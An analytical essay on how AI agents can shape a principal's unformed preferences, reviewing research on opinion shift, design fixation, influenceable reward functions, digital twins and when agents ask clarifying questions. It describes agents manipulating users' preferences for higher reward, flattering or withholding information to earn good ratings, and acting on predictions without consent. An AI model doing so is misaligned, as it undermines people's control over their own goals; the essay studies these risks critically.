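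Their opinions shifted too, though less than their writing did. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. The effect on the writing was about 0.5.

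Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it shared their view, and 30% did when it opposed their view. After the task, Jakesch and colleagues also asked people what they had believed before it, and their answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used. So if an agent asks the café owner afterwards what she wanted at the start, its own drafts may have influenced what she remembers.

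The assistant was deliberately extreme, with 86% of its full-sentence suggestions taking the intended side, and an ordinary one would presumably lean less. Participants took the survey minutes after writing, so the experiment can't show whether the shift lasted. An opinion about social media also differs from a want, and most participants had probably thought about the topic before. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without strong attitudes may infer their opinion from what they have just written. If so, an owner with no view on tone could be easier to move than these writers were, but the experiment didn't test anyone in her position.

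### Drawing with an image generator

Designers who have seen an example tend to reuse its features, even when trying to come up with something different, which researchers call *design fixation*. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many different chatbot characters as they could. The instructions included a picture of a robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty had no further help, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters then counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch.

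In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch had about 3.3 of the 14 features when people had no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. There is strong evidence that both tools increased fixation, but the difference between them is small. Most of the effect may therefore come from looking at pictures, whether a person or an AI made them.

The other results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that people with Midjourney produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. But the estimated ranges for the effects on the number and variety of ideas include zero, and originality fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drop that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call negligible.

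The prompts people typed into Midjourney help explain the fixation. Of 117 prompts, 52 contained a word from the instructions, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned many humanoid robots, and sketches had more of the example's features when the images just before them did. One participant said of these images, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it". Others moved away from the example but fixated on Midjourney's images instead, which the researchers call *fixation displacement*. One person who typed "goddess" drew three similar women's faces, all close to the images on the screen. These drawings had low fixation scores because women's faces share few features with a robot.

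Nobody asked the participants which sketch they liked best, so the experiment measured the ideas people come up with, not what they want. Still, the café owner can't come to want a tone that never occurs to her. If she responds to a terse draft by asking for "something a bit warmer", the agent may return a warmer terse draft, and she may never consider a chatty one.

### A reward function that the agent can change

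Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent takes an action in some state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change θ as well as the world, and the score of a step becomes

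R_θ(state, action, next state)

The same person can therefore score the same menu differently at different times. To add up the scores, someone has to decide which θ to judge the menu by.

A second café owner does have a view at the start. She quite likes terse menus and finds chatty ones embarrassing, but she comes to prefer whichever tone the agent prints first. This table shows what each new menu is worth to her in each frame of mind, with no help from the agent counting as zero.

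| | A terse menu | A chatty menu |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | −6 |
| After a terse first menu | 3 | 0 |
| After a chatty first menu | −2 | 5 |

If the agent prints the same tone every time, the totals are as follows.

| Judged by | Four terse menus | Four chatty menus | Ten terse menus | Ten chatty menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 8 | −24 | 20 | −60 |
| Her preferences as each menu arrives | 11 | 9 | 29 | 39 |
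| Her final preferences | 12 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The agent should print terse menus if we go by the principal's initial preferences, and chatty ones if we go by her final preferences. If we go by the preferences she has when each menu is printed, it should print terse menus for a short job and chatty ones for a long job, because only a long job has enough later chatty menus to make up for the first.

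Optimising for **current preferences**, meaning those the principal holds at each moment, allows the agent to put her through something she dislikes if she enjoys the results for long enough. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them after some exposure. The first exposure scores −100 points and each later one scores +100, so for any run of more than two steps the best policy is to change his preferences. They also prove that, for a one-way change between two reward functions, causing the change is optimal over a long enough run if the average reward afterwards is higher than the best average without it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks work roughly like this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

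**Final preferences** permit even more, because initial objections are given no weight. Converting Bob is then the best policy even with only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to the usual training of language models on comparison labels, in which people judge a reply after reading it. A model can get good ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them. The café owner's approval of a finished menu is the same kind of judgement.

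Judging an agent by a person's initial preferences looks safer, but it can hold her to views she would have outgrown. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when a developer trains the reward model, the best policy by this standard keeps him believing them and would convert him back if he recovered. Retraining the model later may not help, because he would ask for the same thing again. This standard also doesn't rule out influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, an assistant should talk him into that life and keep him in it.

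The first café owner started with no view on tone, so every menu scores the same against her initial preferences. Judging the agent by those preferences would let it show her anything, because that standard protects only goals that have already formed.

A developer could try training the agent to look only one draft ahead, so that it gains no later reward from changing the principal's taste. That removes some kinds of influence, but an agent rewarded for her immediate reaction may show her flashy drafts that she soon tires of. Clickbait works this way, and a system with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it.

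Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find fault with each. Their own most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy only if every version of the person that could exist would find it at least as good as no help. For the second owner, no mixture of the two tones passes, so the agent can't help her at all. At the start, she would rather have no help if more than a quarter of the menus were chatty. Once she has come to love chatty menus, she would rather have no help if fewer than two-sevenths were.

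The numbers also can't show whether a conversion is good. They would fit someone who dreads her first swimming lessons but comes to love swimming, and few people would blame the friend who talked her into going. Carroll and colleagues likewise note of Bob's example that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome.

### Standards for choosing drafts

Even if nobody can say which taste the owner should end up with, we may still be able to judge whether she arrived at it fairly. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" for this purpose. They argued that when people construct their preferences, measuring them is more like architecture than archaeology, because the process helps build values instead of uncovering them. A code can set out how to reduce faults in that process.

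A building code can rule out a weak staircase without specifying how many bedrooms a house should have. A code for drafts could likewise forbid an agent to show six polished terse drafts and one clumsy chatty one, without specifying which tone the owner should choose. It might require the agent to make the drafts equally good, vary their order and tell her what she gives up with each. Both of her menus could meet those requirements. Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An agent predicting what she would pick from a printer's lopsided display should presumably reproduce the display's faults, while one helping her decide should correct them.

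The idea has had at least one small trial. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, two managers of oyster habitats practised the methods on a familiar decision before applying them to the real one. This was meant to stop them giving too much weight to the most important feature, as people seem to do when choosing between road safety programmes. Their final weights appeared free of this bias. Two people are very little evidence, but an agent could easily copy the practice step by having the owner rework last year's menu before asking her about the new one.

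Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would want if she knew more or had thought harder. To serve these, the agent would have to tell the owner that chatty descriptions need smaller type, or that her regulars will read the grandmother story fifty times. That helps if she is still learning how to get something she already cares about. But even after she has learned all this, a terse or a chatty opening could leave her with different tastes, neither better informed than the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences don't settle such cases.

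Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI assistant to the norms of its role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better. It helps the person make an informed choice, and it lets her values change without manipulating or restricting them. Such an agent would tell the owner that either tone could work, show her both and not press her. This advice is sensible but vague about the troublesome case, where an agent opens with a terse draft because it has to open with something. That isn't obviously manipulation. They don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and think society will have to decide on one.

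*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, comes closest to giving limits that a developer could measure. The agent tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: her short-term wants and her deeper commitments shouldn't stay in conflict. The agent should be wary of a family story that charms her today if she has always kept her family out of the business.
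- Reflective endorsement: at the end, she shouldn't wish that the agent had taken some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the agent shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, for instance by claiming that terse menus sell more food when it has no evidence.
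- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open, perhaps by printing 50 menus instead of 5,000.

Reflective endorsement uses her final preferences, so both menus pass easily. Bounded influence deals more directly with the choice of a first draft. At each step, a developer measures the distance between her expected preferences with the agent and her expected preferences under the baseline. One limit applies to the distance at each step and another to the total. Suppose 0 represents a preference for terse menus and 1 a preference for chatty ones. If she would be at 0.5 under the baseline and the agent's terse opening moves her to 0.3, the distance is 0.2 per step, or 2 over ten steps. Whether that is too much depends on the limits, which Kanwal and Tran don't specify. They don't specify the baseline either, though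 they suggest that for an AI tutor it could be a human tutor.

The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose the first draft, and an owner becomes devoted to whichever tone she sees. Her taste is equally likely to end at 0 or 1, so its expected value is 0.5, the same as under the baseline. The formula therefore gives an influence of zero, even though the coin toss determined what she wants.

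### Human designers influence clients too

Human designers also have to show something first, and their clients often come to share their taste. Teachers and therapists change what people want as part of their job. Carroll and colleagues observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. This comparison with human helpers is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent should have no influence at all, since such an agent could never show a draft. The comparison is less reassuring about an agent that works for thousands of people.

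Suppose 10,000 undecided owners would otherwise split evenly between terse and chatty menus, and a first draft shifts the split ten percentage points toward its own tone, about as much as the favourable assistant shifted opinions about social media. If many designers serve these owners and half of them open with each tone, the shifts cancel out and 5,000 menus are terse. If one agent serves everyone and always opens with a terse draft, 6,000 menus are terse. The agent influences each owner no more than a designer would, but it makes the menus more alike. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which generative AI tools improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse.

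Repeated jobs add to the agent's influence. After the menu, the agent may design the owner's website, her sign and next year's menu, each time starting from the taste it recorded on the first job. A human designer can do the same with a loyal client, but he has too few clients to learn which opening drafts win over undecided people. Training an agent on approvals from thousands of jobs could teach it to use those drafts, even if nobody set out to find them.

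Clients can also look through a designer's past work and choose him for his taste, whereas most people in the social media experiment didn't notice that their assistant had a slant. But that experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and people may overlook a designer's slant just as easily.

In some ways an agent is better placed than a designer to limit its influence. It can prepare good drafts in six tones almost as easily as in one, while a designer who charges by the hour might show two. A developer whose agent serves 10,000 owners also has enough users to run the experiment with randomly assigned first drafts. If the approved menus nearly always match the first draft's tone, the developer should stop treating approval as evidence that the agent chose the right tone.

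## Whether prediction can replace consultation

A developer whose agent has served 10,000 café owners has records of what each one saw and what each one approved. Perhaps the agent doesn't need to show the next owner anything. It could work out from those records which menu she would end up liking, and print it. The argument has four steps:

1. Once the owner has seen a menu and lived with it, she will react to it in some way.
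2. That reaction is predictable from other people's reactions and from her own past.
3. The agent can therefore predict it before she has any view on tone.
4. An agent that knows which menu she will approve can print it without consulting her.

This argument seriously challenges the idea that only interaction can settle an unformed goal. It doesn't require her to want anything yet, because a prediction can be about what she will want later. The second step matters most, and researchers have tested similar claims on survey answers, photographs and research ideas.

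### Customers with no history

Streaming services make predictions like this. If someone has liked ten songs, a service can find other listeners who liked the same ten and recommend another song those listeners liked. For a new customer it has no such matches, so it has to rely on what most people like, perhaps adjusted for age or region.

How well an agent can predict one person's taste from other people's depends on how much people agree. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* distinguishes shared taste from private taste, which comes from a person's own history. According to *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, studies commonly find that individual differences explain at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements. If they explain exactly half, perfectly predicting the average person's rating still leaves errors about 71% as large as giving every item the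 same score would.

People also agree less about some things than others. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, a model trained on some viewers could predict how beautiful others found a film from moment to moment, but it was less accurate for *Loving Vincent*, which is animated in oil paint, than for the documentary *Home*. A person's taste in the tone of a menu is probably also one of the harder things to predict from other people's.

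A short description of the customer may not help much. *One stout to rule them all* (2026) gave several language models brief notes on some beer drinkers' preferences and a list of beers the drinkers had tried. No model accurately picked out their favourites, and despite the notes, one sometimes suggested well-known styles that didn't suit the drinker. The test was small and informal, and the models are now dated. Services with plenty of data also let users correct their predictions. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a music recommender that keeps a written profile of each listener, and tests whether adding a request such as "more jazz" changes what it recommends.

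### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model then received one person's material and tried to answer new questions as that person would. The revised version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 as the model.

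The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The interview and surveys, with a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
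| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, race, politics and similar facts were barely better than assuming that she was typical. Using the interview closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of the person's own answers, and adding surveys closed two-thirds of it. Even a random fifth of the interview transcript gave 67.1% accuracy. This supports step 2 if the agent has spent some time learning about the person.

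An earlier version of this study is often cited for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, and is not the proportion of answers that matched. By the same relative measure, predicting the most common answer to each question would score about 75% in the revised study without using any information about the individual.

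The survey mostly covers subjects on which adults tend to have views already, such as religion, family and confidence in institutions. Park and colleagues removed questions that repeated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to four in ten. Much of the success therefore came from recovering attitudes that participants had already formed.

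The economic games are a harder test, because people had to decide what to do with money in front of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographic details and 0.28 for guessing the sample average. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The two-hour interviews gave the model a lot of information about people's beliefs, but didn't help it predict how they would divide the money.

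### Digital twins facing new questions

*Digital twins* are models meant to answer as particular people would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents a dataset for building them, with over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted withheld answers 87% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to sharing news articles. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. A twin's answer scored 1 if it matched the person's exactly. The score fell in proportion to the distance between the two answers, so a miss of one point on a seven-point scale scored 0.83.

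| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy for individuals | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of the demographic details made no significant difference to the twins' accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, which measures how well they ranked people from low to high on each question. Suppose two café owners would rate a chatty draft 3 and 5 out of 7. Predicting 4 for both is off by one point each time. Predicting 4 and 6 is equally inaccurate, but it correctly identifies who likes the draft more. An agent working for one owner needs to predict whether she will like the chatty draft more than the terse one, which neither accuracy nor this correlation measures directly.

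Predictions about groups can be good even when predictions about individuals are poor. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that used no interviews or individual records, yet got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time on opinion surveys. The twins did worse on groups, with an average answer typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues liken this to the error from surveying about ten people. But even a perfect group forecast has limited use for a single menu. If 60% of undecided owners end up preferring terse descriptions, an agent that predicts this correctly and prints terse menus for everyone will still disappoint the other 40%.

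Park and colleagues' results are more encouraging than Peng and colleagues', and a better model may be part of the reason. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and their twins resembled a model with no personal information more than they resembled the people. Park and colleagues found the opposite when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 both interviews and surveys. But Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest. The difference in questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues predicted answers to one part of a survey partly from answers to other parts, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about things that the original 500 questions often didn't cover. Predicting how an owner will react to menu descriptions for the first time is more like Peng and colleagues' task.

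*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues that showing digital twins can predict withheld answers doesn't establish how many people a researcher can avoid asking.

### Beating a person's own second answer

The best result for prediction comes from a study of photograph ratings. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answer 35 interview questions from a language model. A system learned from the interview and 255 of each person's ratings, then predicted the other 45 with an average error of about 0.55 points. When the participants rated those 45 photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their original ones by more than the system's average error.

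Other participants also tried to predict the ratings from the same 255 examples and a summary of the interview. They did worst of all the predictors, and their errors were biased towards their own tastes. Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI system may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than other people can, or even than that person's future self can.

The comparison with other people is more striking than the one with the café owner's future self. Suppose she prefers the chatty draft on nine days out of ten. Her answers on two different days will agree 82% of the time, because she picks chatty on both days 81% of the time and terse on both 1% of the time. A forecaster that always says "chatty" will be right 90% of the time. It predicts her answer better than her own answer on another day does, but only because it ignores the days when she prefers terse. For the same reason,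 the 79.5% in Park and colleagues' study is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on accuracy.

The system also needed a lot of consultation before it could predict anything. Most of its accuracy came from the ratings, since a conventional image model trained on them had an error of 0.561, compared with 0.549 for the full system. If the owner had already judged 255 menus, an agent could probably predict her view of the next one, but by then she would very likely have a view on tone herself.

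### Models of expert taste

Researchers have also tried to train models on *research taste*, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to predict which paper had more citations. They tested the models on 1,000 further pairs and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised one model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, and a difference of about one point on 1,000 pairs could be chance. The trained model did just as well on papers published after its training data ended.

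This shows that a community's verdict is fairly predictable, but citations add up many researchers' decisions, so individual quirks largely cancel out. Choosing the better of two papers is also easier than coming up with one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write over 90,000 research proposals using only pre-2026 literature, then compared them with human papers published in 2026. As a benchmark, they measured how closely the human papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that level in the papers they cited and 18% in their ideas. The proposals matched the problems people worked on far more often than the specific approaches.

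Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones worst, so these were probably not good ideas that nobody had tried yet. An agent could have a similar problem with the owner's menu. It might correctly predict which of two drafts she will prefer but still fail to write the one she would have loved.

Individual experts are harder to predict from their peers. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 participants with relevant qualifications compare pairs of AI-written research reports. Two participants who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. At that rate of agreement, someone who knew the majority's choice for every pair would correctly predict an individual participant's choice at most 70% of the time.

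Some newer systems therefore learn from the individual, as DITTO does with a person's emails. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each researcher on that researcher's ratings and rankings. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) separates how good an idea is on shared criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, from how a particular researcher weighs those criteria. It finds that researchers disagree substantially, especially when one idea is better than another on some criteria and worse on others. Both systems start by asking the researcher to judge examples.

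### Stable, idiosyncratic and path-dependent reactions

Whether the agent can skip consultation depends on what determines the owner's reaction. Some of her reactions are stable and predictable. She will dislike a menu that her customers can't read, as nearly every owner would, even if she has never thought about type size. Many of Simonson's inherent preferences may be like this. For such reactions, step 2 is true, and asking her would waste her time.

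Other reactions are stable but particular to one person. For example, the owner may hate chatty descriptions, in any order and under any label, because they remind her of a former business partner. Her reaction is already settled, but other owners' records don't contain it, and her own probably don't either. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) observes that no set of inputs fully captures a person. A better record might make her reaction predictable, but showing her one chatty draft would reveal it in seconds.

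Her reaction may instead depend on the path by which she meets the options. Suppose the agent has an excellent model of undecided owners, which makes these predictions about her:

| First draft | Tone she will come to prefer | Chance that she approves the final menu |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | Terse | 90% |
| Chatty | Chatty | 90% |
| Full of jokes | None of them | 40% |

The agent now knows not to open with jokes. But it can't learn from the forecast whether to open with a terse draft or a chatty one, because its choice determines which prediction applies. Even if the chances were 92% for terse and 88% for chatty, an agent that chose terse for that reason would be assuming that she should acquire whichever taste is easier to satisfy, which is a judgment about what is good for her that the forecast doesn't provide.

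Accurate predictions don't show that a restaurant owner would have wanted the same menu whichever draft she saw first. If an agent always shows owners a terse draft first, predicts that they will want terse menus, and is right 90% of the time, it would seem to have discovered their taste, even though the first draft may have shaped it. Randomly assigning first drafts would show what else owners might have come to want.

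Current simulations aren't reliable guides to such effects. Peng and colleagues' twins didn't reproduce the *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular beside a clearly worse version of itself, or the *compromise effect*, in which people favour the middle option. Nor did they show people's tendency to keep a preselected option when the test was newly designed, although they showed it strongly in a well-known test, probably because the model's training data included the published result. Park and colleagues simulated five published experiments, and the sizes of the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92. But even when the simulations used interviews and surveys, their effects were typically about five times too large. Such a model might identify which opening draft influences people most but greatly exaggerate its influence.

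### A forecast is not permission

Step 4 has a problem even when the prediction is correct. Suppose the agent prints 500 chatty menus for a café without asking the owner, and she loves them. She can still object that it should have asked, since the café's voice was hers to choose. The agent's correct prediction that she would approve doesn't answer this objection.

Medical ethicists have discussed the same problem for patients too ill to decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose an AI system that would predict which treatment such a patient would want. An earlier proposal relied on the preferences of demographically similar people. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains, critics objected that treatment should reflect the patient's own values, so Earp and colleagues' system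 would learn from personal material such as the patient's social media posts.

When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in many places aim to do what the patient would have chosen, a standard called *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, and a moral claim, that acting on the answer is right. A prediction addresses only the factual question. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that predictions also differ in kind from preferences that a patient has formed, thought about and explicitly authorised others to use. That seems right, but an unconscious patient can't authorise anything at the time, and the alternative to a prediction is often a relative's guess. The agent can phone the café owner, so it has less excuse for not asking, though a mistake in the menu would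 do far less harm than a mistake in medical treatment.

People are often glad to let someone else choose. They order the chef's menu or tell a hairdresser to do whatever will look good, and would find a long list of questions tiresome. If the owner says "you pick the tone", the agent may pick it. This holds even when her taste depends on the path taken and no prediction favours one path over another, because she has given the agent the right to choose.

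This is a good reply for many choices, but the agent's authority to make them comes from the café owner's decision to delegate. If she hasn't delegated the tone, the agent might predict that she would if asked, but it still has to ask, just as a man who correctly predicts that his neighbour would lend him her car still has to ask for it. By custom, anyone who hires a menu designer implicitly leaves the letter spacing to him, and an agent can reasonably assume the same. It is less clear that the café owner has also delegated the tone.

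She may also misunderstand what she is delegating. When she says "Pick the tone I'd like," she may assume that there is a right answer for the agent to find. If the agent expects her to come to like whichever tone it shows first, it should tell her so before she hands over the choice.

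## When a long-running agent should check back

An agent that has to consult the café owner can still choose when to do it. Suppose she asks it for a website with the menu, a booking form and a page about the café, and it expects the work to take six hours. She might as well build the site herself if it comes back with every small question, but if it never checks with her, it may spend those hours on a site she doesn't want.

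### What a check is worth

A simple rule weighs the work a check might save against what the check costs:

value of checking = p × q × L − c

Here p is the chance that the agent is heading the wrong way, q is the chance that the check reveals this, L is the work lost if nobody notices, and c is the effort the check takes.

The figures in this example are invented. The agent has a 40% chance of being on the wrong track, which would waste all six hours of work. A question takes ten minutes and a draft takes 30. If the owner has a formed goal, either check reveals a mistake 90% of the time. If her goal is unformed, a question reveals a mistake only 10% of the time and a draft 70%, because she can react to a draft even when she can't answer a question.

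| | Ask a question | Show a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Formed goal | 0.4 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.17 = 2.0 hours | 0.4 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.7 hours |
| Unformed goal | 0.4 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.17 = 0.1 hours | 0.4 × 0.7 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.2 hours |

So the agent should ask about the look of the site and show her a draft to settle its tone. Given these figures, asking about a formed goal is worthwhile if the agent has more than a 3% chance of being wrong. For an unformed goal, the threshold is 12% for showing a draft and 28% for asking a question.

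The rule leaves out the harm a made-up answer can do. If a question about tone turns the agent away from an acceptable site in one in ten of the cases where it was on course, the average loss is 0.6 × 0.1 × 6 hours, or about 20 minutes, compared with a gain of only about four minutes from asking before this harm is counted.

When her goal is unformed, p is best read as the chance that she would send the finished site back. But seeing a draft can lower that chance by leading her to prefer the tone the agent had already picked. The rule counts only hours, so we can't use it to judge whether this is a good way to save them.

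### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent can use the rule only if it notices that it may be wrong. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE*, using the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. They gave the agent a vague, model-written summary of each fault report, and gave the full report to another model that played the user. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions told them to. When they were required to ask, every agent fixed more faults, up to 74% more than when working from the summary alone.

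In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and could decide whether to ask questions. When told that asking questions was critical, Claude Sonnet 4 decided correctly 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder, which programs about as well, never asked, whatever its instructions. Llama 3.1, given the same instructions as Claude, asked questions about 93% of the reports that were already complete.

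Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Sonnet 4 asked about four per task and Qwen about six, but they got similar amounts of information. Sonnet searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still leave a lot unasked. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, then writes the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best and completed 67% of the tasks. To measure the value of asking, Li and colleagues tested two cheaper models under three conditions:

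| Tasks completed | No questions | Questions first | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but the agents stopped asking too soon. Even the most thorough of the nine models had complete answers about only 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, when it stopped. The instructions also told the agents to clarify important details, so these results don't show how often they would have asked unprompted.

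*CONTRA* (2026) describes a way to choose which questions to ask. Models that decide for themselves often miss necessary questions, while an older method, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA has a model write programs based on different possible answers to a question, then checks whether the programs behave differently. If they all behave the same way, the agent loses nothing by guessing. This is close to estimating L before deciding whether to ask.

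In both *Ambig-SWE* and *SWE-Clar*, the simulated user has the missing information from the start. Li and colleagues also left out design work that was hard to assess objectively, and where a real client had changed a requirement, they kept the final version. These choices were sensible for a test with a clear pass mark, but they mean that the large gains from asking apply to goals the user had already formed. The gains don't show that questions would help the owner with her tone.

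### Early or late

The work a check can save shrinks as the agent proceeds. If the owner's website is on the wrong track, a check at the start saves six hours and one halfway through saves three. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of information at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's actions already depend on the missing information. If C has reached 0.4, at most 60% of the original value is left.

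To test this, Gulati and colleagues removed one piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the run. The table gives the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. "Goal" means what to deliver, and "input" means which data to use.

| When the agent learned it | Missing goal | Missing input |
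|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a run. Information about the input lost value more slowly, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. The samples were small and the runs short, typically 6 to 20 actions. On a set of programming tasks, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

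In separate sessions where agents could ask at any point, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Letting an agent ask questions throughout a job can make it perform worse. When Li and colleagues allowed this, GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with assumptions they should have dropped.

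This is a good reason to ask early about anything the owner can already answer. It is a weaker reason to avoid later checks, because the simulated client knew every requirement from the start and had nothing to learn from seeing the work. The owner may have no view on tone until she reads a page the agent has written.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of their interruptions and changed the requirements in 5%.

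Independent data show a different pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between user messages. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and they rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

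The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different users. Anthropic's data cover its customers generally, while the public logs come from early adopters working on open-source projects. Both studies also used language models to classify much of what happened, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

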